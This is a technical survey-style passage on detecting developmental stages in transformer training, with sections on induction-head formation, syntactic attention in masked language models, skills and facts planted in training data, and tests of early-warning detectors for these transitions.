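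LR1 has the firmest interpretation because the target is known exactly. The tasks average to zero, so zero is the best prediction for a network that ignores the context. The average squared prediction reached its minimum slightly after step 1,000. When Hoogland and colleagues trained other networks on a fixed list of tasks, the early predictions were closer to those of the average task on the list than to zero. The memorizing predictor also gives the average task's predictions before it has seen any pairs.

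More than one change occurred during LR2. At first, the network got better at predictions early in the sequence and temporarily worse at later ones. Around step 23,000, its gain from the later pairs stopped growing, while its gain from the first few kept growing until the end of the run. The plateau rule placed no boundary there, which could be a miss or could be correct because the change was gradual.

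The collapse in LR3 and LR4 affects layer normalization, a step that rescales the network's activations and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In the last such layer, many of these weights went to zero, so the network's prediction came to depend on only a few coordinates. Weights that act on the other coordinates then had little effect on the output, which lowers the LLC, so Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the LLC's fall. This argument requires layer normalization weights that are exactly zero, but those in the middle layers only became small. The collapse happened without weight decay, which therefore can't be its cause.

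The stage boundaries match the timing of these changes only roughly. The weights in the last normalization layer began to shrink towards the end of LR2, and those in some earlier layers began to shrink halfway through it, so the collapse began before the boundary at step 40,000. The errors on very large inputs also changed at several points between about step 23,000 and step 130,000.

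## Induction heads and syntactic attention in language models

Unlike in-context regression, ordinary text has no exact formulas for what a transformer should predict. When Hoogland and colleagues ran their plateau rule on a small language model, they could instead check part of the result against the induction circuit, which other researchers had already reverse-engineered. This circuit copies patterns from earlier in a text. It usually forms in a narrow window early in training, so researchers can also look for it in public models.

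### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a text begins "green lamp fell green". A model that continues the earlier pattern should predict "lamp" next. This takes two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and stores information about that previous token at the current position.

| Position | Token | Record |
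|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | none |
| 2 | lamp | follows "green" |
| 3 | fell | follows "lamp" |
| 4 | green | follows "fell" |

In the later layer, an induction head compares the current token, "green", with these records. The record at position 2 matches, so the head attends to that position and raises the score of the token there, "lamp". The rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form this circuit, because its heads can't use each other's output.

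Models can build an induction head in at least one other way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of it in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. An earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that position. An alarm triggered by a previous-token head could miss induction in a model that uses this method.

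### Scores for the heads and for the behaviour

Researchers usually test for induction with a sequence of $n$ random tokens repeated once, because memorized phrases are no help there. The prefix-matching score of a head is its average attention to the token that induction would predict,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\text{attention}(i \to i-n+1).$$

For the sequence A B C D A B C D, $n$ is 4, and the head at position 5 (A) should attend to position 2 (B). *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98.

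The score measures where a head attends, but not whether the head changes the prediction. Olsson and colleagues therefore also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. The previous-token head is usually measured by its average attention to the token just before the current one. The behaviour itself can be measured by how well the model predicts the repeated half of the sequence, or by how much its predictions improve with longer context in ordinary text.

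A fixed threshold can mislead in models with very short contexts, because uniform attention over four tokens puts 0.25 on the right one. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, simulated random attention and found that a score had to reach 0.72 to be clearly above chance with four tokens of context, and 0.16 with 16.

### What caused the jump in in-context learning

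Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the loss was at first less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. In the same window, induction heads formed and the training loss had a visible bump.

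The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with the induction circuit. On the opening of a *Harry Potter* novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

All of this evidence is correlational. Another change, such as learning to pass information between layers, might have produced induction heads and other forms of in-context learning at the same time. Olsson and colleagues also had only one run per model, and about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so a match in timing is weaker evidence for the large models.

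They tested causation by changing the architecture. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. They replaced each key $k_j$ with a mixture,

$$s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where each head learns its own $s$ between 0 and 1. The key for "lamp" can then include part of the key for "green", so a head can do the matching without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models gained the in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the jump came earlier. This is good evidence that the ability to match on the previous token controls when the jump happens, at least in small models.

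Olsson and colleagues also deleted heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with those layers, the deletions show that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but not that they account for most of it. They did not delete heads from the large models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

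The claim also depends on the definition of in-context learning. The score measures the gain from longer context, while many researchers use the term for learning a task from a few examples in a prompt. Aoyama and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt, who found that this few-shot learning relies mostly on a different set of heads. The formation of induction heads is therefore a poor reference date for few-shot learning.

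### Separating the parts

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) later intervened on individual parts of the circuit. They took the last checkpoint before a public language model could complete a repeated pattern, and forced some of its heads to attend as they did in the next checkpoint. Replacing the attention patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing ability. The earlier network could already use the information but mainly lacked the right attention patterns. It needed both a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern.

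In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) deleted one part at a time from finished circuits in the Pythia models. Across seven capabilities and three model sizes, deleting one part left a median of 17% of the capability, while deleting a random head left all of it. If each part contributed separately, 50–83% should have remained.

This seems to contradict experiments by Singh and others, which Barez and colleagues summarize. In those experiments, many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, their contributions were mostly additive, and only the total changed sharply. The results are compatible if heads with the same role add to each other while the two roles depend on each other. Ten weak induction heads can together have the same effect as one strong one, but they all need the output of a previous-token head. A detector that follows a single head may then find a gradual change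 where the model's behaviour changes abruptly.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues used a language model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Earlier work had already explained the induction circuit in this architecture. Their rule was to divide the model's 50,000 training steps into stages at plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC).

| Stage | Steps | Change matched to it |
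|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | predictions approach the statistics of adjacent token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | the model starts to use token positions and learns common three- and four-token phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form, and the gain from longer context grows |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | none found |

LM1 can be checked quite precisely because the best prediction from the current token alone is how often each token follows it in the data. The model's predictions came closest to these frequencies around step 900, when their cross-entropy against the frequencies was 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. The predictions then moved away from the frequencies as the model learned to use more of the text.

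The boundary at step 8,500 is the most interesting for stage detection because it falls between the times when the two parts of the induction circuit start to form. Two first-layer heads attended more to the previous token during LM3 and LM4, while the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose only during LM4. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why the LLC fell during LM3, but they suggest it may be related to how the heads interact.

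The parts developed partly at the same time. The heads that later made up the circuit began to write to and read from the same directions during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs measurably changed. Some other first-layer heads also attended more to the previous token during LM2. The boundary at step 6,500 is therefore a reasonable date for the rise in previous-token attention, but too late for the start of the circuit.

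How well the rule did depends on which change sets the reference date. The boundaries at steps 8,500 and 17,000 enclose the growth in the gain from longer context well, but they cut the formation of the whole circuit in two. Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes only after they had the boundaries, but they took the induction measures from earlier work, which left them less freedom to find a match by chance.

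LM5, the stage with no match, takes up about two-thirds of training. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up as separate stages in the LLC of a whole network, so smaller changes during LM5 could have gone unnoticed.

### The LLC of a single head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied individual attention heads in the same type of model. They estimated an LLC for a single head by letting the sampler move only that head's weights, and tracked this LLC through training. They could also measure the loss on a chosen type of text, such as computer code, to find out how much the head's weights matter for that text.

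The curves for the heads were similar at first and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by distance with a standard clustering algorithm, using no information about what the heads do. The groups matched a separate classification of the heads into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads. Multigram heads help predict common short sequences of tokens, which may have gaps. The second-layer multigram heads ended training with higher LLCs than the induction heads, which follow a simpler rule.

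This is fairly strong evidence that the LLC can tell heads apart, because the two classifications come from different measurements. It is weaker evidence that the LLC can date changes, because the clusters are based on whole curves and Wang and colleagues assigned the head types at the end of training.

At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same LLC when the loss covered all the training text. When the loss covered only code, one had a clearly higher LLC than the other. Wang and colleagues then deleted each head in turn and found that the head with the higher LLC mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. In-context learning also developed at different times in the two heads. LM4 therefore contains at least two overlapping changes, which the LLC of the whole network did not separate.

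The same method found gradual changes in LM5. Wang and colleagues measured LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only patterns that such a model can learn. On this text, the LLCs of multigram heads in the first layer began to fall during LM3, and those of second-layer heads during LM5. They interpret this as heads losing simple patterns as they learn more complex ones. This doesn't explain why the rule placed a boundary at step 17,000, but it suggests that the network was still reorganizing after that step.

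These estimates share the weaknesses of the LLC for a whole network, and Wang and colleagues trust their order more than their size.

### Public models and the gaps between their checkpoints

Howe looked for the circuit in models that other groups had trained. In five sets of checkpoints from Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token head appeared first. At 1.07 billion training tokens, the highest previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the highest prefix-matching score was 0.019. At the next checkpoint, prefix matching had reached 0.93, and the model's advantage on repeated text had risen from 0.02 to 9.7 nats.

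OLMo and OLMo-2, two generations of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same order. Howe had fixed the thresholds in advance, at 0.10 for the previous-token score and 2 nats for the advantage on repeated text. At 8 billion tokens, an OLMo model had a previous-token score of 0.43 but an advantage of only 0.71 nats. Its advantage passed 2 nats by 12 billion tokens. An OLMo-2 model had a score of 0.22 and no advantage at 1 billion tokens, and its advantage had passed 2 nats by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion.

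This order is expected if these models use the two-head circuit, since the induction head needs the previous-token head's output. But the order doesn't show that the previous-token score can be used to predict induction. No public collection includes models that were prevented from learning induction, so nobody can measure the score's false-alarm rate using public models.

All five Pythia sets changed at the same checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens. But the Pythia checkpoints near the change are at steps 512 and 1,000, so one model could have changed at step 550 and another at step 950, and they would still appear to change together. Howe's purpose-built runs, which differed only in their seeds, made the transition between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a spread narrow enough in relative terms to fit inside such a gap.

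Wide gaps between checkpoints also make lead times nearly meaningless. For the OLMo-2 model, the lead could be anything up to about 20 billion tokens. If both heads form within one gap, the checkpoints can't show which formed first.

### Batch size and context size

Aoyama and colleagues measured how the date depends on the training setup. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, varying the batch size $B$ (sequences per step) and the context size $C$ (tokens per sequence). They fitted each prefix-matching curve with three straight segments and took the end of the flat first segment as the date. Together with six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the dates followed

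$$\text{steps} \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

With a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With a batch of 128, it gives about 1,300 steps, or 170 million tokens. With a larger batch, the transition therefore comes after fewer steps but more tokens, so anyone comparing two runs has to say which unit they are using.

Model size made no measurable difference once batch and context size were included. Across 35 models, the predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986. With two extra seeds in each of six setups, the dates also varied little. But because the dates span a very wide range, individual predictions can be far off despite the high correlation. For Pythia, which uses a batch of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, the formula gives about step 400, yet Howe found almost no prefix matching at step 512.

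OLMo is a harder test of the formula because it was not part of the fit. Its models were trained on about 4 million tokens per step, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Aoyama and colleagues left them out because they expected the transition to be over by the first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. For any context between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, their formula puts the transition at 1 to 1.5 billion tokens, yet Howe's OLMo model was still below 2 nats at 8 billion. The formula gives the start of the rise and Howe dates a later threshold, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, which was the same in all the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained.

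The gap between the internal and behavioural dates also depends on the setup. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate formula for copying accuracy. By this formula, with a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, accuracy rises at about step 9,000, roughly three times as late as prefix matching. At Pythia's settings, the two dates are about steps 400 and 450. A lead time measured on a model trained with small batches may therefore mostly disappear in one trained with large batches.

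Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contain a repeated token pair. More repetition hardly changed when the transition happened, but it made prefix matching rise faster and end higher. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads did not form at all, probably because such short passages contain too few repeats.

### Whether the date is random or predictable

Baherwani and colleagues argue that capabilities emerge at random times. They used ten Pythia runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and tested whether each model could continue a repeated pattern. Every run at 160 and 410 million parameters learned to do so, while some of the smaller models never did. The timing varied widely between seeds, although larger models learned earlier on average.

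Dong says this conclusion is wrong for induction. In Dong's account, the induction head forms at about 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token head forms. For example, if the previous-token score passes 0.5 at step 600, the prefix-matching score should pass 0.5 at about step 745. Dong fitted the ratio on five Pythia models and tested it on six others, with a median error of 5%. The ratio in an OLMo model was 1.244.

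The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a date can be unpredictable before training starts and still be predictable once part of the circuit has formed. Baherwani and colleagues did not test whether the previous-token head predicts the date in their runs, and Dong did not test whether the dates vary between seeds. The two studies also dated different events. Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the right answer to one prompt became the most probable, which can happen long after the heads have formed.

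Dong's evidence is weaker than a 5% error suggests. The six test models were five Pythia variants trained on deduplicated data and a larger Pythia model, all with the same batch and context sizes. Howe's results suggest that such models all make the transition between steps 512 and 1,000, so predicting the same step for every model might have done nearly as well. Dong instead compared the previous-token head with 200 random heads, which are easier to beat than that constant prediction. The dates are also interpolated between checkpoints, so the data can't support an agreement as close as 1.244 with 1.241.

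The obvious test is to apply a fixed precursor rule to the runs that Baherwani and colleagues used. These Pythia models have ten runs per setup, so they avoid Howe's objection that public checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual seeds because there is only one run per setup. The wide gaps between checkpoints matter less for abilities that appear at very different times in different runs. The small models that never learned to continue the pattern could serve as negative runs, although some might have learned it with more training.

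Such a test would also have to handle abilities that a model later loses. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find when a model learned a task, which works only if the model keeps solving the task afterward. They checked this assumption on their own tasks. But Howe found that in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the highest prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training.

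### Syntactic attention in BERT-type models

A different transition happens in masked language models such as BERT, which learn to fill in words deleted from a sentence. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), by Angelica Chen, Naomi Saphra and others, describes how some attention heads in these models come to connect grammatically related words, a pattern it calls syntactic attention structure.

The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) compares a model's attention with a grammatical analysis of the sentence. In "the old dog barked", "the" and "old" both depend on "dog", and "dog" depends on "barked". If the model's attention picks out the correct link for two of these three words, its UAS is 2/3. Like the prefix-matching score, the UAS requires knowing in advance what to look for, because someone has to supply the correct grammatical links.

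The score spiked during a steep drop in the loss and then levelled off while the loss kept falling steeply. The model's accuracy on a grammar test began to improve only after the structure had formed. The study therefore divides what looks like one drop in the loss into two transitions, the onset of structure and the onset of grammatical ability. Both transitions also appeared with continuous measures, so they don't depend on a threshold in the scoring.

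A detector that uses only the loss would probably find a single change here. Measures of complexity may be better at detecting when structure begins to form. Hoogland and colleagues note that two such measures spiked as the structure emerged: the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights, and the number of dimensions that its word representations occupy.

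The study also intervened during training, because the order of the two onsets alone would not show that the structure matters for grammar. It added a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended between grammatically linked words. According to Barez and colleagues, suppressing the structure this way delayed the grammatical ability. This is better causal evidence than deleting heads from a finished model, but the penalty may also disrupt other uses of the same attention, which could explain part of the delay.

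An experimenter could test a detector by varying the strength and timing of the penalty to change when the transition happens, much as weight decay changes when grokking happens. Batch size should also change the transition's timing, since Aoyama and Wilcox found that it affects the timing of syntactic attention and induction heads in much the same way.

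## Skills planted in the data, and runs in which a skill cannot form

Changing the training data controls a skill in a more targeted way than penalizing attention, the method used in the syntax experiment. Experimenters can plant a skill by adding examples of it that the network would otherwise never encounter. They can decide when and how often these examples appear, but not when the network learns the skill. A planted skill is therefore useful as a testbed only if researchers know how exposure to the examples leads to learning.

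### Many parity tasks in one dataset

In a simple case, Michaud and colleagues combined 500 subtasks in one dataset. Each subtask is a sparse parity problem on three of 100 bits. The input also contains 500 control bits, and the one that is on identifies the subtask. Each batch of 20,000 examples contains about 6,900 from the most common subtask, about 11 from the hundredth most common, and about one from the rarest.

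Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned when the loss on it fell below 0.1 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. If every subtask needed the same number of examples, the learning time would be inversely proportional to the subtask's frequency $p$. They had expected this, but measured

$$\text{steps to learn} \propto p^{-0.81}.$$

A subtask that appeared a tenth as often took only about 6.5 times as long to learn, so the network learned it from about 35% fewer examples. The paper leaves the reason open.

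One run of this kind provides hundreds of reference dates, because the experimenter can measure the loss on each subtask separately.

### How learning time depends on frequency

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), Nam, Fonseca and colleagues derived the inverse relation from a simplified model of the same task. Their model gives each skill two weights, $a$ and $b$. On an example of that skill, the model's output is $ab$ times the correct parity (+1 or −1), and the target is $S$ times the parity. A skill with frequency $p$ therefore contributes $\tfrac{p}{2}(S-ab)^2$ to the average loss. Examples of other skills don't affect these two weights, so each skill develops independently. If the weights start equal, the skill's strength $R = ab$ grows like one mode of a deep linear network, except that all skills have the same target strength and their frequencies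 set their speeds. With learning rate $\eta$,

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = 2\eta p\,R(S-R).$$

From a starting strength $R_0$, a skill reaches half its final strength at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2\eta p S}\ln\left(\frac{S}{R_0} - 1\right).$$

The next table works this out for two skills whose frequencies differ tenfold, with $\eta = 0.01$, $S = 1$ and $R_0 = 0.001$.

| Share of examples | 5% of final strength | 50% | 95% |
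|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | step 1,980 | step 3,450 | step 4,930 |
| 1% | step 19,800 | step 34,500 | step 49,300 |

The rare skill takes ten times as long to reach each level, so both skills reach a given level after the same number of their own examples. The common skill is almost complete long before the rare one begins to improve.

With this starting strength, one skill reaches 95% before the next reaches 5% only if it is at least 2.5 times as frequent as the next. When Nam and colleagues used frequencies proportional to $k^{-1.6}$, the most common skill was three times as frequent as the second, so the periods in which those two are learned would be separate. The fourth was only 1.4 times as frequent as the fifth, so their periods would overlap.

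### Predicted and observed learning times

The simplified model has the parity functions built in, whereas a network has to find the relevant bits. To account for this, Nam and colleagues added a constant that slows learning by a factor of 22. They fitted it to a network that learned a single skill, then used it to predict when a second network would learn five skills. Both networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and each skill used three of 32 bits.

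All five skills began to rise at about the predicted times, which is good evidence for the formula because its constant came from a different training run. The networks took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill because several hidden units contribute to it, each with its own S-shaped curve, and the slowest units delay the end of the rise. The formula therefore predicts the start of a transition better than its end.

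Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five skills. The time each skill took to reach 5% of its final strength was inversely proportional to its frequency, as in the model.

Michaud and colleagues measured a different exponent, 0.81, which would have the rare skill in the example reach half its strength at about step 22,300 instead of step 34,500. They used cross-entropy instead of the squared error that Nam and colleagues used. They also used the optimizer Adam, which takes relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients and might therefore speed up rare skills, but neither study tests this explanation. Anyone who plants a skill should measure the relation in their own training setup before relying on a predicted step.

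With a fixed dataset, the number of examples also determines whether the network learns the skill at all. Nam and colleagues found that their networks needed about 800 examples of a skill. With $d$ examples, where $d$ is below 800, their model predicts that the network will reach a fraction

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - d/800}$$

of the full strength. This is 29% for 400 examples and 3% for 50. Real networks learn even less from very few examples than the formula predicts. A dataset with 50 examples of a skill would therefore make a useful negative run, because the network trains on the skill repeatedly without learning the rule.

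Making the network too narrow is a less reliable way to block a particular skill. A skill takes about four hidden units, and small networks usually use their units for the most common skills. But in some runs they learned a rarer skill at the expense of a more common one.

### Facts inserted at known steps

Parity datasets consist entirely of planted skills. Researchers have also inserted facts into ordinary pretraining text at known steps, mostly to study memorization.

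In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented people and places. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 steps apart. After every step, they measured the log-probability of key phrases from the passages.

The log-probability rose immediately after each insertion. The researchers looked for its peak in the next 50 steps, because the optimizer averages gradients over time and so spreads the effect of one batch over several updates. The gain then faded by about as much between 10 and 100 steps after the peak as between 100 and 1,000, which means the probability itself fell roughly as a power law.

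Learning a fact therefore looked like a series of small jumps, each followed by forgetting. If the gap between a fact's appearances is longer than the time the model takes to forget the gain from one appearance, the gains never build up. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold. They estimate that with a batch size of 128 instead of 2,048, the model would completely forget each gain after dozens of times fewer training tokens. Whether an insertion schedule produces lasting knowledge can thus depend on the run's batch size.

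The immediate gain did not depend much on how far pretraining had progressed, though it was larger in the larger model. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) argues that later checkpoints are worse at acquiring new knowledge. The two results may not conflict, because that study continued training on text from new domains, whereas Chang and colleagues inserted isolated passages into the original data.

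Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, isolated the effect of a single example. They trained small GPT-2 models in groups that shared a seed and were bit-for-bit identical up to step 199. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in one model's batch with a text containing a 194-token passage about a real person. Another model in the group got a similar passage about an invented person, and a third kept the original batch.

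Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other one. The advantage was 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, with the same sign in all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect a difference for either passage. This is reasonably good evidence of forgetting for the invented person, where the test could detect an effect of 0.025 nats. For the real person, the test could detect only effects of 0.079 nats or more, so it would probably have missed the original effect of 0.044 nats even if none of it had faded.

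The weights changed much more than the predictions. By the end of training, the distance in weight space between a model with an inserted passage and its unmodified twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. A detector based on this distance would show a large, lasting change from an example that no longer had a detectable effect on the model's predictions. But the loss barely rose along the straight line between the two sets of weights, so the two models were nearly equivalent in function.

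### Doses, delays and feedback

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times. The texts with zero copies serve as negatives within the same run, since the model never trains on them but still goes through the same general changes. For the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens remembered less than models trained on 100 billion. Experimenters should therefore report how frequently a text appears in the training data, as well as its number of copies.

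Six more runs confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the model had forgotten them by the end. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it retained more of them than when the same copies were spread over the whole run. An early insertion can therefore have two reference dates, one for learning and one for forgetting, and testing only the final model would miss both.

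*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) came closest to controlling the learning itself. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to a set of invented facts, then adjusted how many copies of them to add to the upcoming data to keep that probability near a planned curve. At the end of training, the probability was 0.05, compared with a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. This algorithm could produce the same learning curve in several runs. Testing stage detectors would require a target curve that rises abruptly, and nobody knows how closely a model could follow one.

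Their run contained ten experiments, which together changed 1.8% of the data. In separate tests, interactions between the experiments were negligible. This makes it more practical to plant several skills in one expensive run, though the tests would have to be repeated for skills that depend on each other.

### No detector test on a planted skill

Bordt and Pawelczyk also planted something closer to a skill by replacing 0.09% of the training data with synthetic mathematical reasoning problems. The model became much better at such problems, including some that needed more steps than any in training. They compared this model with one trained without the problems, but did not use the comparison to test a stage detector.

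No published work appears to test a stage detector on a synthetic skill planted in natural text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) comes fairly close, with experiments on synthetic biographies and reasoning tasks. But its transitions occur as the data mixture or model size changes between runs, so they don't provide a transition time within one run.

*Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to take a saved checkpoint of a public model, change the data that came next, and repeat only that stretch of pretraining. An experimenter could use this method for a proper test by planting a skill in the data for one copy of the model and leaving the data for a second copy unchanged. Both copies would share the same weights up to the first planted example, so a boundary that appeared in both at the same step would be unlikely to come from the planted skill.

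### Induction in a synthetic language

The most complete detector test with planted data uses an artificial language. Howe trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which the current token sets the next token's probabilities. The sequences also contain repeated stretches, which a model can predict much better if it learns induction. The distance between the copies varies, because in an earlier design the models could find the first copy by its position and didn't need an induction head.

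Howe trained 30 models with identical settings and different seeds, and all of them learned induction. Another 15 runs were negatives, designed so that induction couldn't form. Ten used the same language without any repetition, and the other five had only one layer.

The previous-token alarm went off before the transition in all 30 positive runs. Its timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the timing of the transition, and its median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the transition. The training-loss rule had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold in hindsight to give the best result. In at least one run it went off 25 steps late. Howe also tried the small improvement on repeated text that comes before the main jump, but its timing had almost no relation to that of the transition (rank correlation −0.03).

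The previous-token alarm also improves on a constant forecast. A fixed interval would have to be 1,750 steps wide to include all the transitions. Howe used half the seeds to set an interval from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This 300-step interval included the transition in all 15 remaining runs, but with 15 runs, the true coverage could still be as low as 82%.

None of the 15 negative runs set off the alarm, but this test was easier than Howe intended. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but the highest previous-token score in those ten runs was 0.061, well below the threshold of 0.10. In this language, the previous token gives no information about the next one once the current token is known, so attending to it is useful only for induction.

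### Blind tests of the fixed delay

Howe then fixed the alarm threshold and the interval and tested both blind on new runs.

| Change from the original setup | Transitions inside the interval | Median lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| New table of token probabilities | 9 of 10 | 987.5 steps | 0 of 3 |

These are strong results. The second setup used the same generator with a different seed, so the previous token was still useful only for induction, although Howe describes the setup as an entirely different language. Neither test changed the learning rate or the batch size.

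When Howe changed the learning rate or the batch size, the alarm still came before the transition, but the fixed delay no longer predicted when the transition would follow. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the transition 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A typical gap of 975 steps would become more than 2,200, about twice the upper end of the interval. Howe has since replaced the fixed delay with one proportional to the step at which the alarm goes off.

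### A language designed to cause false alarms

Howe built the language mentioned earlier to try to make the alarm fail. In that language, the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so a model benefits from a previous-token head whether or not it can learn induction. All ten runs in which induction could not form set off false alarms, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Designing this language took three attempts. In one earlier version, the models couldn't learn the dependence on the previous token, so nothing in training favored forming the head. In another, there was so much else to learn that induction didn't appear within the training budget. A negative run of this kind needs a separate check that the misleading component forms.

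Howe's repair was a combined rule that goes off only if the previous-token score and the early improvement on repeated text both pass their thresholds at the same evaluation. On its own, the improvement on repeated text briefly gave false alarms in two of the ten runs that did learn induction. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of either language. In the ten positive runs of the new language, it put the transitions in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

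Howe fixed the combined rule before these runs, but only ten of them were blocked, so the false-alarm rate in the new language could be as high as 26%. It is also unclear why the rule timed the transition so well. The previous-token head forms early in this language for unrelated reasons, so the other signal may have determined when most alarms fired. But that signal was almost useless for timing the transition in the first language.

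The repair also required knowing what else a previous-token head can be used for. In Howe's collection of runs on algorithmic tasks, some networks had formed the relevant structure but could not generalize. No alarm kept its false-alarm rate below 5% in these runs, because the networks that could not generalize showed stronger signs of progress than the successful ones did before their transitions.

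### Planted skills and ordinary text

Planted skills are usually much more clearly separated than skills learned from ordinary text. In the parity dataset, every example uses exactly one skill, and a control bit identifies it. Michaud and colleagues looked for similar structure in the Pythia language models by comparing the loss on individual tokens across model sizes. The loss dropped at one size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, but acknowledge that learning may be gradual, with no separate skills. Some of the sharp drops could be noise, since there was only one run per size.

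Natural skills may also depend on each other. In the solvable model, frequency alone determines the order in which skills are learned. But a language model can't use an induction head until it has something like a previous-token head, no matter how often the text repeats. A detector that separates independent parity tasks might therefore fail on skills that share components.

Michaud and colleagues also grouped tokens by the similarity of their gradients, hoping each group would correspond to a skill. Some groups did look like skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. In the language model, group size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of about −1.24, while their theory predicted −1.08. They checked the method on the parity dataset, where they had set the exponent to −1.4, and recovered about −1.1. This error on known skills was larger than the mismatch in the language model,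 so the group sizes are weak evidence about how often natural skills occur.

For induction, ordinary text is probably closer to the language Howe designed to cause false alarms than to the original one. The word "of" is much more likely to follow "front" when the word before "front" is "in", so a previous-token head helps with common phrases even in text that never repeats itself. An alarm that relies on this head alone could therefore go off in a language model that is not about to learn induction.

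## Do different detectors give the same date?

Models trained on ordinary text have no planted skill to check a date against, so researchers often use one detector's date to support another's. This works only if the detectors agree more often than they would by chance and the date they agree on is that of the transition.

Suppose detectors A and B each divide the same run into stages. A fair comparison matches boundaries that lie within a set tolerance of each other, uses each boundary at most once, and counts the unmatched ones. If A places four boundaries, B places six, and three pairs match, then 75% of A's boundaries and 50% of B's are matched.

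### The LLC and the path of the outputs

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, an earlier write-up of their work on two transformers, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared local learning coefficient (LLC) boundaries with dates taken from the networks' outputs. They recorded the outputs on fixed inputs at each checkpoint and used principal component analysis to reduce them to a path in three dimensions. They looked for training steps where the path turned sharply or briefly circled a fixed point. Because a projection can create such features by accident, they accepted a date only if the feature appeared in all three two-dimensional views of the path.

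The table pairs these dates with the LLC boundaries that they were meant to support.

| Network | LLC boundary | Date from the outputs | Gap in steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6,500 | 7,000 | 500 | 1.08 |
| Language model | 17,000 | 17,700 | 700 | 1.04 |
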